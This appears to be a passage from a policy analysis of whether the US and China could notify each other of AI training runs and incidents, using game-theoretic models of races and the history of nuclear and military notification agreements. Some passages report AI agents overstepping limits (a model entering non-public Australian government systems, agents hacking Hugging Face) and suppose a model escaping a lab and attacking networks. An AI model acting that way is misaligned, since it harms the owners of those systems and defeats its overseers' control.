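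A neutral inspectorate could filter out some of the sensitive information by reporting only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would remove the trade-off in principle, but both states would have to trust the inspectors to be impartial and to keep out spies. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, and the CIA still reportedly used their visits to spy.

### Three inspections or seven

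In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have required on-site inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and the wording of the treaty. They did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive checks.

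Daley points out that neither number was a scientific finding, and an invented example shows why. Suppose instruments record 50 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors choose among them at random. If one tremor is a secret test, three inspections have a 6% chance of finding it and seven have a 14% chance. If five are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to 28% and 55%. Seismologists could improve these estimates, but they couldn't say whether a 28% risk of exposure would deter the Soviet Union, or whether the extra assurance from four more inspections was worth the extra opportunity to spy.

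Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how supporters and opponents of a test ban both used such uncertainty. A state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how useful this was depended on geology, construction and the chance of leaving other evidence. Opponents assumed that evasion would be easy and treated any possibility of it as reason enough to reject a ban, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be.

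Coe and Vaynman put less weight on domestic politics. They think hawks can block agreements mainly because the trade-off prevents states from accepting checks strict enough to satisfy the hawks. If so, filterable monitoring should weaken the opposition. Daley expects opponents to raise new technical doubts each time, and proposes that the two sides test monitoring systems together before negotiating positions harden. A group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, but the work took two decades, and AI training methods change much faster.

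Two governments negotiating about AI would have to decide how large an undeclared training run they could tolerate missing. At the site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, they would have to account for 68% of the chip-hours to rule out a secret run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. To rule out one of 10^25 FLOP, they would have to account for 97%, which would leave the host almost no computing capacity there for secret military work.

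## Does a warning calm a rival or spur it?

The small model assumes that the state always loses 3 from the rival's reaction to a declared run. In practice, the reaction depends on what the rival concludes from the declaration. It might conclude that the state has little to hide, or that the state is about to pull ahead and it must hurry to keep up. Suppose a declaration provokes either a crash programme, at a loss to the state of 6, or no reaction. A state that valued the rival's warnings at 4 and received them only by declaring would still declare as long as the chance of a crash programme was below two-thirds.

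Nobody has measured how governments react to notice of a large training run. The nearest substitutes are a model of competing companies, some older theories about technology races, and two episodes from 2026.

### A warning with two audiences

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (November 2026), Haotian Ding of Renmin University in Beijing models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability in its AI. If it publishes the evidence, outsiders can protect themselves, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. But a competing laboratory will see the warning too. Although the warning contains no technical instructions or test scores, the competitor treats it as a sign of progress, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often than others do. The competitor then either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates, perhaps by bringing forward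 a training run.

The warning gives the competitor reasons for both choices. Confirmed danger makes rushing more costly, because both laboratories suffer in an accident. A sign of progress makes rushing more valuable, because the competitor may still be able to catch up and win the market. Ding's worked example uses these invented values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that a laboratory with evidence of danger is advanced | 70% |
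| Competitor's gain from accelerating against an advanced laboratory | 10 |
| Competitor's gain from accelerating against any other laboratory | 0 |
| Competitor's cost of accelerating | 3, or 6 once a danger is confirmed |
| Advanced laboratory's loss if the competitor accelerates | 3 |
| Any other laboratory's loss if the competitor accelerates | 1 |
| Laboratory's cost of preparing a warning | Anything from 0 to 12, all equally likely |

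Without any news, the competitor would lose 1.4 on average by accelerating, so it keeps to its schedule. After a warning, it gains 4 by accelerating if the other laboratory is advanced and loses 6 if not, so it accelerates if it thinks the chance that the other laboratory is advanced is above 60%. If every laboratory with evidence of danger published it, that chance would be 70%, and the competitor would accelerate after every warning.

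### Why the rival accelerates only some of the time

Laboratories can stay silent, though, and the advanced ones have more reason to. Let R be a laboratory's return from warning, which includes the benefit of fewer accidents and any outside reward, and let x be the chance that a warning makes the competitor accelerate. A laboratory warns if R exceeds the cost of preparing the warning plus its expected loss from the competitor's reaction. The share of laboratories with evidence that do so is

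(R − loss × x)/12,

where the loss is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for any other. Two laboratories with identical evidence can therefore behave differently, because one of them has a valuable lead to protect.

The competitor knows this and discounts the warnings it sees. When R is 4 and the competitor never accelerates, a third of advanced laboratories and a third of the others warn. Advanced laboratories then send 70% of the warnings, so the competitor would do better to accelerate. If it always accelerates, 8% of advanced laboratories warn, compared with 25% of the others. Advanced laboratories then send 44% of the warnings, so the competitor would do better not to accelerate.

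The only stable outcome lies in between. The competitor accelerates after 61% of warnings, while 18% of advanced laboratories and 28% of the others warn. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced laboratories, so the competitor has nothing to gain by accelerating more or less often. The competitor doesn't have to choose at random. Ding gets a similar pattern when competitors differ in how much acceleration costs them, so that some react to a warning and others do not.

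### Rewarding warnings

A government that wanted more warnings could pay laboratories to publish them or shield those that do from legal penalties. In the model, a higher reward persuades more laboratories to warn, especially advanced ones. The competitor responds by accelerating more often, which deters some advanced laboratories until their share of the warnings returns to 60%. There are then more warnings, and each is more likely to lead the competitor to accelerate. A regulator who checked only whether the warnings were genuine and how advanced their senders were would miss both changes.

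Each public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, because defenders act on it, but each time the competitor accelerates, that chance rises by 4 points. Warning therefore reduces risk only if the competitor accelerates less than 75% of the time. The last column of the table averages the effect over all projects, including the 80% that never find evidence of danger.

| Return from warning (R) | Advanced laboratories that warn | Others that warn | Warnings that trigger pursuit | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
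|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

In this model, a modest reward for warning works best, and a generous one does more harm than having no warnings at all. Without any outside reward, voluntary warnings always lower the risk. The laboratory would itself suffer in an accident, so it warns only when it expects the protection to outweigh the danger from a competitor speeding up. This would not always hold if the warning mainly protected the laboratory's own customers while the competitor's haste endangered everyone else. When the return is very low, all laboratories may also stay silent for fear that competitors would pursue them, although Ding gives technical reasons for thinking this less plausible.

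Other research supports the assumption that pursuit makes an accident more likely. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and finds that when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

Compulsory publication would be worse than any reward in the table. A rival would no longer have a reason to discount warnings, so it would accelerate after every one, raising accident risk by 0.2 percentage points. Reciprocal warning also makes declarations compulsory, so a rival would take them more seriously than voluntary ones.

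### A channel the rival cannot see

Ding then lets laboratories report confidentially to defenders. This channel reaches fewer defenders, so each report lowers accident risk by 2 percentage points instead of 3. In the example where a public warning returns 4, a confidential report returns 3.75.

An advanced laboratory that reports confidentially gives up 0.25 and avoids a possible loss of 3. It is therefore indifferent between reporting confidentially and warning publicly when the chance of pursuit after a public warning is 0.25/3, or about 8%. If pursuit were more likely, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, only less advanced ones would warn publicly, and the competitor would stop reacting. If pursuit were less likely, every advanced laboratory would warn publicly and the competitor would react every time. The chance of pursuit therefore settles at about 8%, down from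 61%.

Reporting also rises. About 31% of advanced laboratories with evidence now report it in some form, a third of them confidentially. Among other laboratories with evidence, 33% report it publicly. The reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points.

All this depends on the competitor not seeing the confidential reports. Under reciprocal warning, the state tells its rival directly, so private notice between governments can hide a training run from the public, markets and third states, but not from the government whose reaction matters most. The drop to 8% therefore doesn't support reciprocal warning, though it is a better argument for telling only allies or software companies about a danger, if they can keep the news from the rival.

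### From companies to states

Some of the reasoning does apply to states. Even a notice without details can inform rivals, because a state that declares an unusually large run evidently has the chips and expects the result to be worth the money. The state with the most valuable lead also has the most reason to keep quiet, which is another form of the leader's objection to reciprocal warning. If states received something for each declaration, such as better access to chips, they would declare more, and the extra declarations might provoke more reactions from rivals.

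The benefit of warning in Ding's model is harder to apply to declarations of training runs. The laboratory in the model reports a specific danger that defenders can act on, whereas learning that a training run will start in March gives them nothing to repair. If the 3-point reduction in accident risk were zero, every acceleration in the model would be a loss with no offsetting benefit. A state would then need other reasons to declare a run, either to earn warnings in return or to prevent a panicked reaction to a secret. The model fits incident warnings better, because a government that learns about a faulty or dangerous AI system may be able to protect its own networks from it.

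The model also covers only one-way warnings. A government that expects to hear about its rival's next run, and the one after that, might be less inclined to rush at the first piece of news. It could also ask what a declaration meant, for instance over a hotline. Both possibilities favour reciprocal warning, but the model cannot show how much they would help. It also leaves out satellite surveillance. If a rival has already watched the data centre go up, a declaration may do little to change its view of the state's progress.

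Finally, the competitor in Ding's model can only speed up or keep to its schedule, but a government could also attack. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Races often ended with a losing bloc using military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Deception was common even when the players had agreed to slow down. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the findings come from three facilitators' recollections and players risk nothing by starting a war in a game. Still, it suggests that a model in which the loser at most works harder leaves out the worst reactions.

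### News of an unbeatable lead

Ding assumes that the competitor can still catch up. News of an unbeatable lead would discourage the competitor from accelerating, because it would have less to gain from the chase. If accelerating brought a benefit of 10 against a beatable laboratory and nothing against an unbeatable one, and required resources worth 6, the competitor would hold back if it thought the chance of an unbeatable lead was above 40%. Advanced laboratories would then be the most eager to publish.

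States that announce their strength to deter rivals hope for something similar. But a company can leave one market for another, while a government that believes it has lost a race for military power may see sabotage or force as its remaining options. A rival's response probably depends a great deal on how hostile it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In the model, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up.

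### Knowing how close the race is

A rival can also react to news by working less carefully. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) that racing teams are more dangerous when they know more about each other.

In this model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works is equal to the winner's safety level, and if it fails, it causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a loser, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 1, a team would mind a rival's success as much as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

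Their formulas give these chances of disaster in a race between two teams:

| | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **e = 1, μ = 4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **e = 0.5, μ = 2** | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When the teams also know each other's capability, even a very capable leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. The leader's safety level is the gap between the teams divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% risk of disaster.

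The third row is an exception. At lower enmity, a smaller gap is enough for the leader to feel safe, so openness can help when skill matters relatively little. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information in that situation and to keep it private when enmity or the importance of skill is higher. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust needed for an agreement to race less.

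In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, so their result is the extreme case in which the slightest lead is decisive. Luck also matters in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which is why it favours openness unless small leads are highly decisive. If a small lead barely improves a state's chance of winning, two evenly matched states have little reason to cut corners, so the danger of a close race fades quickly. A weak state that cannot see its rival is slower to become cautious.

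A small lead may be more decisive at some stages of a race than at others. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work and of how long it would take to build. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that small leads had become more decisive by then. They point out that American scientists went ahead with the first test in 1945 despite a lingering fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same course, exchanging detailed information about progress would be safest early in the race and could become dangerous near the end.

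They illustrate the effect of information with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Long-range missiles: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. Its secrecy may have prevented an arms race, but it is hard to know whether any rival would have raced South Africa had it known about the weapons. Most countries without nuclear weapons, by contrast, know they are far behind and accept peaceful nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of trying to catch up.

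The two races between the United States and the Soviet Union are more useful here, because they involved the same rivals at almost the same time. Washington overestimated the Soviet Union in the missile gap but underestimated its progress on satellites, which was partly why President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed the error, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. A truthful warning may therefore calm a rival that had feared worse and spur one that had been complacent.

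A state deciding whether to declare a training run would have to guess what its rival already believed. An honest declaration by China might reassure American officials if they already assumed that it had large hidden clusters, but it could lead them to tighten export controls if they thought the controls had stopped China from training at that scale.

Neither theory accounts for a state choosing what to reveal or a rival responding by building more computing power. They are more informative about how carefully rivals would work after a warning than about whether the rivals would start a crash programme.

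### The Mythos announcement

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from general release but gave access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software. For many unrepaired flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which it could later use to prove that it had known them.

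Seven days later, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was extending its own programme for defenders to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with fewer restrictions on security work. In a blog post of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) said he thought the new model looked like OpenAI's answer to Mythos.

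The timing is consistent with a race, but OpenAI had launched the programme in February and had funded cyber defence since 2023. OpenAI said it was expanding the programme because it planned to release more capable models over the following months, and it did not mention Mythos. Showing that Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans would require knowing what those plans were on 6 April.

Even a proven reaction would be an imperfect example of what Ding describes. Anthropic published test results along with its warning, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the danger alone. Giving defenders better tools is also not the kind of pursuit that raises accident risk in the model. Ding makes both points and notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed the announcement as "fear-based marketing".

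There are a few signs of how China took the news. The Next Web reported unease in Beijing before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, and said officials were drawing up a response but had not yet acted. One Chinese commentary, which ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* quotes in English, described the reasoning behind the release as a bet that only public disclosure of the threat could drive defensive action. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers three things that might happen to a Chinese model of similar ability. Its developer might release it with little interference, officials might give ministries and trusted companies access first, or the model might stay inside laboratories and ministries while outsiders hear only rumours. In that last case, an American company's warning might have been followed by more Chinese secrecy, though it would again be difficult to prove that one caused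 the other.

### The Navier–Stokes rumour

In another case, OpenAI has acknowledged reacting to news of a rival's progress. According to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. It set a large system of AI agents to work on all the open problems, then concentrated on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 88 hours after the effort began, one group of about 10,000 agents found a solution, proving that in these equations a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

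The rumour about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, was exaggerated. They had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity, but not the Navier–Stokes problem. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that OpenAI's whole effort would have cost about $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. He also describes Buckmaster and Alpöge's publication as hasty, so OpenAI's pursuit may have hurried them.

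Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for somebody's AI agents to find it. Knowing that a solution exists makes it worth running a search that might otherwise look hopeless. OpenAI's release of o1 had a similar effect on its competitors, but they could use the product, while the company in this case had only hearsay.

OpenAI says the rumour helped to prompt the effort, but it also gives another reason. It had been training a new model since 28 August, and the model's mathematical performance had improved so sharply that the company wanted to test it on hard problems. OpenAI might have tried the same problems a week or two later even if it hadn't heard the rumour.

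How much OpenAI knew is also disputed. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Buckmaster accused the company of adopting the pair's method after learning of their progress. OpenAI denied this, though its Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar approach. If the method had leaked, the episode would be better evidence of the danger of leaked techniques than of the effect of news of progress alone.

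A government would usually react more slowly than OpenAI did. OpenAI already had a suitable model and the chips to run it, and attempting a mathematical problem posed little obvious danger. A state that heard about a foreign training run might need months to assemble the chips for its own, unless it could take them from other work. The exaggeration in the rumour is more relevant to declarations. If OpenAI had known that the news concerned only the Euler equations, it might have made a smaller effort, or it might have realised sooner which problem could now be solved. Similarly, a state that replaces rumours about its AI with precise information could calm a rival, but it risks showing the rival what to pursue.

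## Have rival states kept warning each other?

Rival governments have sent each other military warnings since 1971. Some continued through wars and suspended treaties, while others stopped when they would have been most useful. Much of the difference seems to depend on how much the sender had to give up.

### Nuclear accidents and missile tests

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, if either could create a risk of war. Each also promised advance notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction.

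The agreement provided for no inspectors, and each government judged for itself whether an incident was serious enough to report. On 9 November 1979, training data on an American warning computer looked like a large Soviet attack. The error soon reached the newspapers, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Carter an alarmed message. American officials could argue that the agreement didn't apply, because no real object had appeared. But a false warning of attack was very close to the danger the two governments had tried to guard against.

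Soviet behaviour also varied. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet officials said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. The 1971 agreement did not cover that accident. In October 1986, an explosion and fire crippled the Soviet missile submarine K-219 near Bermuda, and the Soviet government told the United States within about a day. American forces would probably have noticed the damaged submarine anyway, so the Soviet government had little to gain from silence.

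In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange standard messages day and night. An agreement of May 1988 requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice, through the centers, of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. The notice includes the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact.

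A state gives up very little by sending such a notice. A test can look like the start of an attack, so each side wants the other to expect it, and a surprise test brings no lasting advantage. For a launch from a submarine, the sender only has to name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which keeps the submarine's position secret. The main drawback is that the other side has time to send ships and aircraft to observe the missile. Cheating would also be pointless, because satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines would reveal an unannounced launch within minutes.

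A notice helps only if it reaches the crews who monitor the radar. Norway told Russia weeks in advance about a scientific rocket that it launched on 25 January 1995, but the message never reached Russia's radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him his nuclear briefcase before it became clear that the rocket was no threat.

### What survived New START

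New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, added many more notices. By early 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 of them, about matters such as missile and bomber movements and new types of missile. Inspectors could compare the data with what they found at bases until the COVID-19 pandemic halted their visits in 2020. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine.

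| Notice | After the suspension in 2023 | After the treaty expired in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Missile launches (1988 agreement)** | Both said they would continue | Still required |
| **Large strategic exercises (1989 agreement)** | The United States said it would continue | Still required |
| **Location and status of weapons (New START)** | Russia stopped, then the United States | No longer required |
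| **Half-yearly totals (New START)** | Both stopped | No longer required |

Russia continued to give launch notices after it invaded Ukraine. It gave one before testing its Sarmat missile in April 2022, two months into the invasion. In November 2024 it fired a new missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro and warned the United States about half an hour beforehand. The 1988 agreement didn't require that warning, since Russia described Oreshnik as a medium-range missile. Although the United States was arming Ukraine, Russia had a strong interest in keeping American officers from mistaking the launch for a nuclear attack.

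The 1988 agreement is separate from New START and has no end date, so the duty to announce launches continued after the treaty expired in February 2026. It is harder to confirm how consistently the two sides have complied since then, because they do not normally publish the launch notifications.

The notices that stopped were more revealing, because they showed each country where the other's missiles and bombers were. In 2023 Putin accused the West of helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases. Sharing this information had been fairly harmless in 2011, but now it seemed militarily damaging.

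### Exercises and laboratories

The Vienna Document covers conventional forces in Europe. Its 2011 version requires states to announce an exercise at least 42 days in advance if it involves 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and to invite observers if it involves 13,000 troops. Each state must also accept up to three inspections a year. A state worried by unusual military activity can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours.

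An earlier version of these rules worked well late in the Cold War. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, and many more inspections followed. But a state can avoid some obligations by staying below a threshold, or claiming to. For its Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the number that would have required it to invite observers. NATO governments believed the true figure was far higher. The rules also waive the 42-day notice for exercises held without advance warning to the troops involved, and Russia held many of those.

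The arrangement failed in February 2022. Russia did not answer Ukraine's request to explain the forces gathering near Ukraine's borders. Russia and Belarus maintained that their joint exercise was within the limits, although NATO estimated that 30,000 Russian troops were in Belarus. On 24 February some of those troops advanced on Kyiv. This is the clearest case in which a state would have given up a real advantage by warning honestly, because an honest notice would have revealed the purpose of the build-up. Satellites had already revealed most of the forces, which limited the damage from Russia's silence but did not stop the invasion.

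Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised since 1986 to declare certain laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants each year. Nobody routinely checks these declarations, and for decades fewer than half of the members submitted one. For a country with nothing to hide, the main burden is paperwork. The Soviet Union was running a secret weapons programme when it made its first declarations, and it omitted the programme, which an honest declaration would have exposed.

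Missing declarations are so common under the convention that other states can infer almost nothing from them. An arrangement for AI training could have the same problem if many states treated declarations as optional.

### China's record

China has no launch notification agreement with the United States like the 1988 agreement. China and Russia have had one since 2009 and extended it in 2020 for another ten years, but they are closer to partners than rivals.

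On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. The Pentagon said it had received some advance notice and welcomed it, while Japan said it had received none. The notice was voluntary, so China could choose whom to tell and how much. Notifying the United States revealed little, because American satellites would have seen the launch anyway, and China may have wanted other countries to see it too.

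China's record with crisis contacts is worse. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). China cancelled several military talks in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The military talks resumed only after the two presidents met that November.

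The United States and the Soviet Union usually kept their lines of communication open in a crisis because they feared an accident. Chinese leaders have at times treated contact as a favour they can withdraw. The same practice would seriously weaken an AI channel, since governments would need the channel most during a dispute.

### The AI channel of 2026

The AI channel grew out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent presented this as a move from "opaque to more transparency", as quoted in TechSpot's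 *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026).

China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first round of the dialogue. On the same day, President Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, sees a gap between Trump's public position and what his officials were negotiating.

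The governments published what they had agreed at the end of President Xi's state visit, on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages by the White House and China's State Council, which are nearly identical:

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the forum** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
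| **Subject** | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text doesn't contain it. The difference is probably harmless, though it could matter if an official later argued that an incident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident". Neither passage mentions training.

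The Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Security experts from both countries have called for a military hotline to prevent accidental AI activity from being mistaken for an attack. Neither government had publicly backed the idea when TechSpot reported it a few days before the visit.

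#### Bessent's account and the Shenzhen talks

Bessent gave the fullest description of the channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. The purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

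This is an American account of what the talks would cover, and China's summary in September listed none of these tasks. Testing before release is the one closest to advance notice, because a government that explains how it tests unreleased models may have to reveal something about them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024, about decisions to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the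 new understanding would work.

The promise to keep a human involved covers how the two countries use AI, but gives neither of them notice of what the other is building. They also continued to compete over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

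### What the governments have not published

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. The statements gave no deadline beyond Bessent's word "promptly", whereas the 1988 agreement specifies 24 hours. The governments had also not announced a separate date for the November exchange, and it is unclear whether the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen replaced it. Nothing published by early December had filled these gaps or confirmed that the channel was working.

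The details may exist in private. If they don't, officials would have to improvise during an incident. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries share no criteria for when to give notice and no understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Bessent's description would be hard to apply, as two incidents from 2026 show. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government system that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Both incidents were arguably serious and involved American models, but neither is known to have affected China. It is unclear whether the United States would have had to report them.

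In another case that spring, an AI-assisted intelligence report falsely suggested that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were preparing to board it when officials discovered that the claim came from a chatbot's inaccurate answer, according to anonymous sources cited by TechSpot. China would have had an obvious interest in knowing. But to tell China, the United States would have had to admit that it nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake and reveal something about how its intelligence agencies use AI.

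The governments also depend on companies to tell them about incidents, so a channel between governments can't be faster than the reports companies send to their own officials. Australia's government learned of the June breach only in September. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, doubts whether the two countries would use the channel effectively, and the plan's lack of private-sector involvement is another gap.

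### Why an incident warning is easier to send

An incident warning normally follows an event that could hurt both countries. If an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and starts attacking Chinese networks, the United States wants China to know that nobody ordered the attack. China can then protect its systems and has less reason to retaliate. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the proposed mechanism doesn't require strategic trust, only that both sides acknowledge they are vulnerable.

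A declaration of training comes before anything has gone wrong, and it tells the rival about a project that may put the declaring state ahead. The two governments could therefore agree to warn each other about incidents while disagreeing completely about who should lead in AI.

In the small model, an incident warning can be treated as a declaration that gives up no head start. If the gain from secrecy falls from 10 to 0 and the other values stay the same, the break-even detection probability falls from 40% to 10%. A state would then report an incident if its rival had more than a 10% chance of discovering it and reacting badly.

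But some incidents, like the dangerous findings in Ding's model, do reveal a lead. If hiding a new model's escape from a secure test environment were worth 5, the break-even probability would rise to 28%. A rival would also find it much harder to discover an incident that stays inside a laboratory than an attack on its own networks. States are therefore most likely to report incidents that have already crossed a border, and least likely to report the near misses that reveal the most about their best models.

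Embarrassment is another cost. A government that reports a failure invites blame, and perhaps demands for compensation.

### Could one grow into the other?

The agreements of 1971 and 1988 are the best precedent for gradually expanding a duty to warn. The first covered only launches towards the other country, and the second extended the duty to all launches of long-range missiles. By then, each government had an office to handle the messages and years of experience sending them. An AI channel could similarly begin with incidents, which would give officials contacts, message formats and some evidence that the other side answers. Sun expects designated contacts and agreed ways of classifying incidents to help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

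Incident reports could also lead to questions about training. If China reported that a model had escaped human control, American officials would want to know how capable it was, whether copies existed, and whether its developer was training a successor. Answering such questions repeatedly might make advance notice of training seem less strange. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow it.

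Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different order to the UN Security Council in September. Governments would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and set up a global alert system last. If he is right that alerts need verification, the United States and China have started with one of the harder steps. But the 1971 agreement worked without inspectors, so a simple two-way channel probably doesn't have to wait for verification.

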